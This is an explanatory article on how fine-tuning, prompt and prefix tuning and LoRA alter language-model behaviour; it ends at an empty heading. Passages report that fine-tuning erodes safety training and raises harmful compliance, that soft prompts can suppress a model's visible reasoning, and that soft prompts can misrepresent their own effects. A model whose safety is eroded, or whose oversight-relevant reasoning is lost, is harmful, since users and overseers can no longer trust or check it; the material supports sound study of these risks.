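# How fine-tuning, prompt tuning and LoRA can change a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways

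## What fine-tuning changes and what counts as unexpected

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model. A hospital may want a model that writes discharge letters in its own format, and a software company may want one that can answer questions about its product. Neither can afford to train a model from scratch, so each trains an existing one a little more on its own examples. The model usually learns the task, but it may also change in ways not obviously related to the examples. It may get worse at arithmetic, answer dangerous requests that it used to decline, or adopt a different manner towards its users. Explaining these side effects requires a rough picture of what is inside a model and which parts the training adjusts.

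### Tokens, weights and activations

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

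A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises it through a stack of layers. Current models have between 12 and more than 100 layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, and the more closely one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value flows in. This gives "bank" a different vector next to "river" than next to "deposit". The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back to the original size. MLPs hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so a small change in an early layer carries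 through to all the layers above it.

The weights are the numbers in the matrices that do this work. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate vectors, which the model computes afresh for each text. A developer can therefore change the model's behaviour by altering the weights, or by leaving them alone and altering the input, which changes the activations.

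### From pretraining to safety training

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data. By predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, the model acquires its representations of language and much of its knowledge of the world, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, then on about 100 billion more with an emphasis on science and reasoning, followed by an extension of the text the model can process at once from 4K to 64K tokens. Instruction tuning and the later stages begin only after that.

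A pretrained-only model continues text, so if a user types an instruction, the model may well add more instructions like it instead of following it. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on pairs of requests and good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, needed only about 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, although developers now often use millions. Preference tuning usually follows. In the standard version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare several responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

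Safety training uses these same techniques on harmful requests and suitable refusals. Models vary greatly in how much of it they have had. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compares the documentation of four popular open models. Meta trained Llama 3 in two rounds, using some data meant to increase refusals of unsafe requests and some meant to reduce refusals of borderline ones. Mistral's 7B Instruct model has no moderation mechanism, according to its documentation. When Taraghi and colleagues gave both models 330 harmful prompts, before any fine-tuning of their own, 94% of Llama's replies were safe and 55% of Mistral's, so Mistral has much less safety training to lose when it is fine-tuned.

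The training stages are hard to tell apart in a finished model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched the common open model families for pairs consisting of a pretrained model and the same model with instruction tuning and nothing else added. Only two families qualified, OLMo2 and Mistral-7B. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore leave open whether knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and all later training serves to find a good interface to it. If so, further fine-tuning should disturb the interface more easily than the knowledge.

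The term "base model" can refer to models from different stages of this pipeline. Barolo uses it for a model that has only been pretrained, while Taraghi and colleagues use it for the instruction-tuned models they fine-tuned. Saying that "fine-tuning made the model less safe than its base" makes sense in Taraghi's usage but little sense in Barolo's, because a model that has only been pretrained has not been trained to refuse. Taraghi's usage is more practical for discussing what a fine-tuned model inherits. In that usage, the base model is whatever model the fine-tuning starts from, including all its earlier training. A model that has only been pretrained can then be called a "pretrained-only model".

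### What the loss leaves open

Fine-tuning on example responses adjusts parameters to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the target response with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, θ stands for the model's parameters, and *M* is the number of target tokens in the whole dataset. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. A correct token given probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1, and one given probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6. The loss normally excludes prompt tokens. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used open-source tool, skips them by default when the data are prompt-completion pairs.

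Exponentiating the same average gives perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between unrelated models are unreliable, but a fine-tuned model normally uses the same tokens as its base model. Perplexity on general text is therefore a reasonable check for forgetting, and *A Layer-wise Analysis* uses it for this purpose.

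Every term in the formula belongs to some token in the training set. If the data consist of discharge letters, there is no term for French, arithmetic or a request to write malware. The formula also has no penalty for moving away from the base model, unlike standard preference tuning. Two models can therefore reach the same loss on the training set and behave quite differently on other inputs.

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many different predictors with similar error on data like the training data. These predictors can differ greatly even on a single task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tunes of one model that differ only in the random seed,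 the number that determines the random choices made during training. Both are 60% accurate, but only 20% of their predictions match. That is the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy, so the example is better read as an extreme case than as a typical result.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measures behaviour outside the task more directly, using groups of five models with the same base, data and settings but different seeds. In the worst case, a Llama model with one billion parameters, trained for four passes through a public set of instructions called Dolly, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for harmful answers depending on the seed. The data therefore did not fully determine the outcome. But fine-tuning raised the score above the base model's in every case the researchers tried, so chance alone does not explain the results either. Something common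 to all these runs raised the score, while the seed affected how much it rose. The candidates include the base model's weights, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the length of training and the choice of which parameters to train.

### What each method trains

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Parameter-efficient methods freeze those weights and train a small number of new parameters. (Textbooks often describe this as training "a subset" of the parameters, which is a little misleading because the parameters trained in the common methods were not in the base model.) Some methods put the new parameters inside the network. LoRA adds a pair of thin matrices to existing weight matrices, and IA³ trains three vectors that scale the attention keys, the attention values and the MLP's computations. Other methods add them to the input. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors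 that are placed before the user's text like extra words, and P-tuning and prefix tuning are variations on this.

All of these methods can use the loss above, and in Hugging Face's tool, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA takes one extra setting. But the documentation recommends a higher learning rate for adapters, about 0.0001, because only new parameters are being trained. Comparisons between methods often involve such a difference in settings too.

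In practice, one method dominates. Taraghi and colleagues collected the metadata of 834,963 models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and kept the 49,982 that were labelled as using parameter-efficient fine-tuning and had a readable adapter configuration.

| Method | What it trains | Configurations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Added matrices | 48,007 | 96.0% |
| Prompt tuning | Input vectors | 640 | 1.3% |
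| Prefix tuning | Vectors supplied to the attention layers | 608 | 1.2% |
| P-tuning | Input vectors | 448 | 0.9% |
| IA³ | Added scaling vectors | 100 | 0.2% |

These counts cover public uploads and may not reflect how much each method is used. An adapter that nobody downloaded counts as much as a popular one, and private fine-tunes are not included. The census also gives no figure for full fine-tuning, because the filter removed everything without the label. Still, someone who downloads an adapter today is almost certainly downloading a LoRA, and findings about soft prompts apply to far fewer users.

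### Capability, propensity and style

A change in a model's behaviour counts as unexpected here if the training data contain neither an example of it nor an instruction to make it, even if researchers could have predicted it. Researchers have known for decades that networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but a model that forgets algebra while learning to write discharge letters has still changed unexpectedly by this definition. The definition is unclear in some cases. If a model starts answering harmful questions after training on ten thousand helpful replies to harmless ones, the change is unexpected because the data contain no example of answering a harmful question, though the replies might look like examples of always answering.

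What changes may be a capability (what the model can do), a propensity (what it tends to do) or its style. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast between capability and propensity a mathematical form. For a capability, more is never worse. The chance of success on a task rises with ability θ according to

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

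where *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a propensity there can be too much as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - l))\,\sigma(a(u - \theta))$$

Success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and *A* scales the peak to 1. As *u* goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the capability formula. Refusal fits this shape well, because a model with too little tendency to refuse helps with malware, while one with too much turns away historians and security researchers, a complaint that Barolo also records.

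Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count stylistic preferences among the propensities, which is defensible. But it is useful in practice to treat style separately, because a model that becomes curt or starts putting everything in bullet points may still give the same information and decline the same requests as before. A developer would want to know whether only the style has changed.

Propensity needs to be measured separately from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. Research on fine-tuning often uses two measures of propensity. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, which developers want to be high for harmful requests and low for the rest. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share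 of harmful test requests that the model answers. The two rates may not add up to 100% on the same harmful requests, because a model can also dodge the question, misread it or produce nonsense. Because a broken model can look very safe, Taraghi and colleagues, who measured the share of replies that an automated judge classified as safe, excluded 19 of their fine-tuned models whose conversation had deteriorated too far for the score to be meaningful.

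It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has changed a model's capability or its propensity. Suppose a company fine-tunes a bilingual model on English support tickets, and afterwards the model replies in English to customers who write in French. It may have lost the ability to reply in French, or only become less inclined to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) would put the question in terms of competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully showing it. The easiest test is to ask explicitly for an answer in French. If that fails, the tester can supply the first few words of a French answer and let the model continue, or include some French exchanges in the prompt.

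Perplexity on a correct French reply can also help show whether the tuned model's French has got worse or only its habit of replying in French has changed. If only the habit has changed, the model should assign lower probability than before mainly to the opening words, where English words are now likely alternatives, and about the same probability as before to the rest. If its French has got worse, perplexity should rise throughout the reply.

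In these tests, one fluent French paragraph proves that the model can still write French, but repeated failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. An adapter or soft prompt leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it restores the model's earlier French. That doesn't help a customer who uses the model with the adapter attached. The company may be able to restore a lost habit of using French by adding a sentence to the prompt, but restoring a lost ability takes French training data or a different fine-tune.

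## Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

How far a soft prompt can alter a model's behaviour depends on what the attention layers do with the extra vectors it adds. This effect can be described exactly for a single layer but is still disputed for a whole model. It therefore isn't clear that soft prompts are less likely to have side effects than other kinds of fine-tuning, even though they leave the base model's weights unchanged.

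### From written prompts to trained vectors

A hard prompt is ordinary text placed before the user's input, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative". All its tokens come from the model's vocabulary. A developer can write one by hand or have a program search for a good one, but the search is difficult because tokens can't be adjusted by small amounts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that finding the best hard prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

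Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant described in 2021, gets around this by not requiring the prompt to consist of tokens. The developer trains a few extra vectors by gradient descent and puts them in front of the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token of the user's text. These "virtual tokens" are the same size as word embeddings but need not match any word.

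P-tuning also trains input vectors. In the original version, a small auxiliary network generates the vectors during training, and they can go between the words of a template as well as in front of it. P-tuning v2 puts trained vectors at every layer, which makes it nearly the same as prefix tuning.

Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) works directly on the attention layers. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) define it as giving each layer its own trained keys and values, which the user's tokens attend to as if they came from earlier text. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) uses a slightly narrower definition, in which training produces one vector per position and layer, and the model's frozen matrices compute both the key and the value from that vector.

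Prefix tuning trains many more numbers than prompt tuning for the same number of positions. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 trained numbers. A prefix of 20 positions has about 5.2 million, because it has a separate key and value at each layer.

The embeddings of a hard prompt's tokens form a soft prompt, and the keys and values that the model computes from a soft prompt form a prefix. Neither conversion works in reverse, so prefix tuning is the most expressive of the three methods, but it is not the best choice for every task. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) tried prompt tuning and prefix tuning as ways of storing a model's experience with earlier problems, and prefix tuning did worse overall despite having more parameters.

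Even one trained vector can have a large effect. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single virtual token instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively. On the theoretical side, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* how to build a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class if it gets the right soft prompt. But they chose the transformer's weights for this purpose, whereas a developer has to work with weights from ordinary pretraining.

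### One attention layer and one prefix vector

Suppose an attention layer is processing one token of the user's text. Its query matches the key of token *j* with score *z*ⱼ, and token *j* has the value vector *v*ⱼ. The attention weights and the output are

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}}, \qquad t = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Now add one prefix vector with score *z*₀ and value *v*₀. It takes a share α of the attention:

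$$\alpha = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_r e^{z_r}}$$

The numerator for each of the user's tokens is the same as before and only the denominator has grown, so every old weight shrinks by the same factor:

$$a'_j = (1-\alpha)\,a_j, \qquad t' = \alpha v_0 + (1-\alpha)\,t$$

This is the central result of Petrov and colleagues. The new output is a weighted average of the old output and a fixed vector. If "river" got three times as much attention as "deposit" before, it still does. The user's text affects α but not *v*₀. The derivation assumes that the layer's other inputs have not changed, which is true of the first layer. A soft prompt acts exactly like a one-layer prefix there, according to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), so the result also covers prompt tuning.

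Here is an example of what this rules out. Suppose the layer is processing "bank", and *e*ᶻ is 3 for "river" and 1 for "deposit". The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the value vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the output is (3, 1). A new task might require the reverse weights, 0.25 and 0.75, which would give (1, 3).

A prefix vector with *e*ᶻ = 4 and value (−1, 5) takes half the attention. The other half still splits three to one, into 0.375 and 0.125. The output is the midpoint of (3, 1) and (−1, 5), which is (1, 3), so the prefix produces the right output for this text without reversing the attention.

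The same prefix fails on a second text in which "bank" already attends mostly to "deposit". There the old output is (1, 3), and reversing the attention would give (3, 1), but the prefix pulls the output towards (−1, 5), directly away from the target. Changing α affects how far the output moves, but not in which direction. Full fine-tuning can learn the reversal itself because it can change the matrices that produce the attention scores.

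A longer prefix supplies several fixed vectors, and their mixture can vary with the text. In practice, Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input, so this flexibility was mostly unused. Even in principle, a longer prompt does not always help. The 2023 paper on universality also constructs, for a given single layer that meets some mild conditions, two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the layer reproduce. In the paper's experiment, a small LoRA on the layer's MLP learned such examples almost perfectly.

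The formula also implies that a prefix always has some effect, because *e*ᶻ is never zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves that for a network made of one standard attention head, every prefix changes the network's function. The effect can be tiny, but prefix tuning, unlike LoRA, cannot start from exactly the base model's behaviour.

### Eliciting skills and teaching new ones

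Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. They trained one with a single layer and a single attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning on descending order raised accuracy on that task to 85%, but accuracy on ascending order fell to 0%. Training a one-vector prefix on descending order instead gave 0% accuracy on descending order. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not change that.

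Prefix tuning did much better when the model had already learned the skill. Another small model had learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) with nothing in the input to indicate which to do, so it performed each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix's fixed vector pushes the MLP towards one of them.

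A prefix can also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-vector prefix taught the model to sort and then add one with 93% accuracy. The same method reached only 1% on a counting task, in which the model had to replace each number with how often it occurred. In a smaller model, a LoRA with the same number of trained parameters as a 12-vector prefix learned to count with 92% accuracy, while the prefix stayed at 0%.

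From this Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts, soft prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach tasks that need new attention patterns. The counting result supports the first claim better than the second, because LoRA changed only the MLPs in that experiment, so the attention matrices were frozen with both methods. The relevant difference may be that a modified MLP can transform each token according to its content, whereas a prefix adds the same few vectors every time.

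Because prompt-based methods cannot teach a model much, Petrov and colleagues infer that they will not make it lose pretrained skills. The skills do remain in the weights, but the four-task model got almost nothing right on the other three tasks while a prefix was attached. Petrov and colleagues also suggest that such methods may be unable to steer a model towards new harmful behaviour. But a large pretrained model may not need to learn anything new to answer a dangerous question, and the same researchers take the success of adversarial prompts as evidence that safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them. Taraghi and colleagues found that prompt-based methods reduced safety more often than LoRA did.

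### Deep models and the comparison with LoRA

The one-layer result does not carry over unchanged to a deep model. The first layer's output feeds the second layer, so a prefix in the first layer changes the queries and keys that the second layer computes. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Write μ for the fixed vector that the first prefix adds, and *H* for the second layer's frozen query and key matrices multiplied together. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the second layer's score between positions *i* and *j* is

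$$\big(\alpha_i\mu + (1-\alpha_i)t_i\big)^{\top} H\,\big(\alpha_j\mu + (1-\alpha_j)t_j\big)$$

When multiplied out, this expression contains the term μᵀ*H*tⱼ, which can raise the score of some tokens over others. A prefix could therefore make later layers attend more to negations, for example. It cannot change *H*, the rule for which pairs of tokens match, in this way.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that prefix tuning does change attention patterns in modern models and that its poor results need another explanation. The paper compares the final-layer attention of LLaMA2-7B-Chat before and after prefix tuning, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest, and the patterns differ visibly. This difference is consistent with the two-layer formula, so the finding corrects a common reading of Petrov and colleagues more than their mathematics. The evidence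 is thin, because the attention maps show one example from each of two datasets.

Their second piece of evidence is a measure of how similar a tuned model's internal vectors are to the base model's, with 1 meaning identical. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it was 0.998 for LoRA, 0.880 for a prefix of 16 vectors and 0.796 for one of 64. But a drop in similarity shows little about what the model has learned, because any prefix changes the context. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) put meaningless padding, matched in length to trained prompts, in front of the input of another model, Gemma 2. The padding shifted the internal states in much the same ways as the trained prompts did, and it made the model worse at the task.

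The alternative explanation in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* is that the prefix and the user's text compete for attention. If all scores were equal, a 32-vector prefix would take half the attention from a 32-token input but only 1% from a 3,200-token one. A long prefix can therefore leave little attention for a short question, and a prefix can have almost no effect when the text is long. Yu and colleagues prove a related result for very long hard prompts, which with high probability make a transformer give the same answer to every query of the same length that ends in the same token. If the competition matters in practice, a prefix trained on short questions could gradually lose its effect in a long conversation, and the developer might see the base model's behaviour return even though the prefix is still in place.

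Prefix tuning did badly in these experiments. On a test of labelling emotions in online comments, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 5.6% with prefix tuning and 36.2% with LoRA. But the prefixes may have been undertrained, because the training sets had only one example per class and the paper reports a single learning rate of 0.00002, a fifth of what Hugging Face recommends for adapters.

Gupta and colleagues come to nearly the opposite view of how prefixes compare with LoRA. Their theorem concerns one attention layer and one fixed text, and counts how many independent directions each method can add to the layer's value vectors beyond those the base model already produces. A prefix of *m* vectors can add up to *m*. A LoRA of rank *r* changes values only by acting on the tokens present, so it can add at most the smaller of *r* and *t*, where *t* is the number of independent directions among those tokens'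 vectors. Neither can exceed the number of unused directions, ν:

$$D_{\text{prefix}} = \min(m, \nu), \qquad D_{\text{LoRA}} = \min(t, r, \nu)$$

For a text with 50 independent tokens and plenty of unused directions, a 32-vector prefix can add 32 directions, while a rank-8 LoRA can add only 8. A rank-64 LoRA can add 50, which is more than the prefix. Under the theorem, then, either method can add more directions, depending on the prefix length and the LoRA rank, although in current use the number of vectors in a prefix is often larger than the rank of a LoRA.

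The disagreement with Petrov and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two results measure different things. Gupta and colleagues hold the text fixed and ask which outputs are possible, while Petrov and colleagues ask whether the model can follow a new rule across many texts. In the "bank" example, a single prefix vector could produce the right output for one text, but the same vector failed to make the model follow the rule across many. Petrov and colleagues also trained their LoRAs in the MLPs, while Gupta and colleagues attached theirs only to the key and value matrices of the attention layers, where their theorem applies.

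*ReasonCACHE* shows that prefix tuning can work well in a model of ordinary size. Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked reasoning examples, trying prefixes of up to 1,024 vectors. The best prefix scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, ahead of both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On competition mathematics it stayed near the base model's 13%, while the two weight-based methods fell to about 10%. These results are evidence against the idea that prefixes are too weak for modern models. Prefixes may still mainly elicit abilities the model already has, since an instruction-tuned model of this kind can already reason to some extent.

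### The coin experiment

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use probability to analyse the limits of prompting. A model trained to predict many kinds of sequence has to infer the kind from the beginning of each sequence. An ideal model would do this by Bayes' rule, starting with the frequencies seen in pretraining and updating them with each new token. A prompt gives this model extra evidence, so it can only move the model to probabilities that some evidence would justify.

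They tested this on coin flips, where the ideal predictor is known. They trained a small transformer on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin whose probability of heads (its bias) was drawn evenly from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the best prediction for the next flip is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Then they adapted the model to a single coin of bias 0.2. A hard prompt here is a short run of made-up flips. Six flips with one head bring the ideal prediction close, to 2/8 = 0.25, but they are too few to keep it from shifting as real flips arrive. No hard prompt of six flips was optimal, but a soft prompt of six vectors was. It was tuned on sequences of 50 flips, half the pretraining length, and worked almost as well on sequences of 200. Trained vectors can evidently put the model into a state of confidence that no six real flips would produce.

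The second target was an even mixture, in which half the sequences came from a coin of bias 0.2 and half from a coin of bias 0.8. The ideal predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, moves to 0.68 after a single head, and never goes above 0.8. The pretrained predictor also starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.67 after a single head, but it reaches 0.92 after ten heads in a row. A prompt of three heads and three tails lowers that to 0.78, but it also lowers the prediction after a single head to 0.56, because made-up flips cannot make the model more cautious late in a sequence without also making it more cautious early on.

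The reason lies in the shape of the model's beliefs. After *h* heads and *k* tails, the belief that the coin has bias *p* is proportional to

$$p^h(1-p)^k$$

After at least one flip, this curve has one peak, at *h*/(*h* + *k*). The mixture has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing in between. A balanced prompt puts the curve's peak at 0.5, which is not the bias of either coin.

Strictly, the argument covers only hard prompts, since soft prompts are inputs that did not appear in training. Genewein and colleagues therefore tested soft prompts and found that they improved predictions on the mixture but did not reach the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and a rank-4 LoRA both reached it.

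Soft prompts may do more than elicit learned skills. A soft prompt made a transformer with random, untrained weights predict the two-coin mixture nearly as well as the ideal predictor, though only up to the 50 flips used in tuning. That network had no learned skills to elicit. It is also unclear how the coin result applies to language models, because their pretraining data already contain countless mixtures and nobody can list the tasks in them. The experiment is evidence that a prompt cannot reach some targets, but it is less useful for predicting which ones.

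### Side effects with frozen weights

Aleksandrov and colleagues found that prompt-based tuning can have the side effect of stopping gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from writing out the analysis it normally produces before answering. They trained soft prompts and prefixes to label online comments, using only the correct labels as targets. The tuned models answered directly and scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for the base model. When the researchers trained the prompts in a way that kept the analysis, scores were lower, in one case 0.48. Anyone who relied on the analysis to check the model's answers would have lost it, and could not have detected the loss from the task score.

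The same study found a less visible change in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. Developers sometimes delete rarely used experts to save memory. Soft prompts of 100 and 200 vectors gave similar scores, 0.833 and 0.816. After the researchers deleted the half of the experts used least with each prompt, the model still scored 0.814 with the 100-vector prompt but produced no readable answers with the 200-vector prompt. The failure came from deleting three experts that handled few tokens but were essential. When the researchers kept those three and deleted three others instead, the model scored 0.803 with the 200-vector prompt.

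### Reading a soft prompt

A developer can read a downloaded hard prompt, but a soft prompt is a sequence of vectors in the same format as word embeddings. The obvious way to inspect it is to replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that this produces gibberish, and that using the gibberish as a prompt loses the soft prompt's entire performance gain.

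Even if a soft prompt's nearest words formed readable text, that text would be no more reliable as a guide to what the prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) hypothesised in *Prompt Waywardness* that for any text of a given length, some soft prompt performs almost as well as the best one and has that text as its nearest words. A prompt that sorts film reviews could then read as an instruction to translate into French. Their experiments supported this, producing working soft prompts whose nearest words were irrelevant to the task or even contradicted it.

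This is possible because the nearest word gives only a vector's approximate position, while the network's output depends on the exact position. Moving a vector by 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates may not change its nearest word. But if a later layer adds up those coordinates with weights of 1 and −1, the sum can change by about 41. The model also doesn't receive vectors that lie between word embeddings during pretraining, so nothing ensures that a vector near "translate" will have a similar effect to "translate".

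Newer methods use a model to interpret the vectors instead. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts for hundreds of language tasks. They then trained a copy of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to produce each task's written instructions from its soft prompt. They tested the translations on new tasks by using them as hard prompts and measuring how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones. The translations scored 0.22 on average, roughly 32% of the original soft prompts' score of about 0.70. InSPEcT, an earlier method that has the model describe a soft prompt without extra training, reached 13%.

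The 32% partly reflects a limit of written instructions. On the training tasks, even the correct human-written instructions scored only about 0.2. A plain description of the task evidently leaves out most of what makes a soft prompt effective. The missing information could include anything from the preferred answer format to quirks of the dataset.

Some translations were accurate, such as one that identified a prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Others were fluent but wrong, such as one that turned a prompt for grading sentiment on a five-point scale into an instruction to label sentences "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO". Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that their translator learned to describe the task, not how the soft prompt solves it. It had no examples of soft prompts with side effects, so there is little reason to expect its translations to show that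 a prompt for sorting reviews also makes the model more likely to answer dangerous questions. A developer would have to attach the prompt and ask the model dangerous questions to find that out.

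## LoRA and the structure of low-rank updates

LoRA changes how the weight matrices transform every input, whereas a soft prompt leaves those matrices unchanged. LoRA can change a model substantially even though it trains few numbers, because the size of the change also depends on how large those numbers become and whether they all act in the same direction. Researchers can measure both from the weights, and the results help explain why some LoRA fine-tunes damage a model much more than others.

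### The update

A weight matrix *W* turns an input vector *x* into an output vector *Wx*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing *W* and adding the product of two thin trained matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *A* and *B* contain 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for this matrix, or one for every 256 in the original. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so before training the model behaves exactly like its base.

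The rank-1 case shows what the update does. *A* is then a single row *a*, *B* is a single column *b*, and the layer's output becomes

$$W'x = Wx + \gamma\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

The product *a*·*x* measures how much of one pattern the input contains, and the layer adds the vector *b* scaled by that amount. A rank-8 update does this with eight pairs of patterns and output vectors. Its output is therefore a mixture of eight directions, but the rank doesn't limit the size of that output.

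The scaling factor γ is usually α/*r*, where α is a constant the developer picks before training. Since *BA* is a sum of *r* pairs, dividing by *r* makes the sum something like an average. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that this scaling makes early training look almost the same at every rank. Some developers keep α at 32, so γ falls from 4 at rank 8 to 0.125 at rank 256. Others set α to 2*r*, so γ is 2 at every rank. Two rank-256 adapters can therefore differ 16-fold in γ, although training may offset some of this difference by making the values in *A* and *B* larger or smaller.

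A developer also has to choose which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, usually those that compute queries and values. When they did this in GPT-3, rank 1 was about as accurate as rank 64 at turning questions into database queries (73.4% versus 73.5%). They did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave one in a language absent from pretraining as a likely exception. Thinking Machines got better results from adapting the MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 LoRA on the MLPs beat a rank-256 LoRA on the attention matrices with about the same number of trained parameters, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLPs alone. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. Rank alone therefore doesn't fully describe a LoRA fine-tune, because γ, the learning rate and the choice of matrices also matter.

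In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small new layers called bottleneck adapters. Each adapter projects a vector of *d* numbers down to *m* numbers, applies a non-linear function, projects the result back up and adds it to the original vector. An adapter has 2*md* + *d* + *m* trained numbers, or 69,640 if *d* is 4,096 and *m* is 8, which is close to the number in the LoRA example. The non-linear step prevents a developer from folding the adapter into an existing matrix. A LoRA has no such step, so the developer can compute *W* + γ*BA* once and store the result as an ordinary weight matrix.

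The other method is IA³, which Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. It trains three scaling vectors per layer, with every entry starting at one. It also folds into the weights, since multiplying an output coordinate by 1.2 is the same as multiplying the matching row of the matrix by 1.2. IA³ can rescale every row of a 4,096-row matrix with 4,096 trained numbers. The resulting change can have rank 4,096, though it uses a sixteenth as many numbers as the rank-8 LoRA.

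### Singular vectors and intruder dimensions

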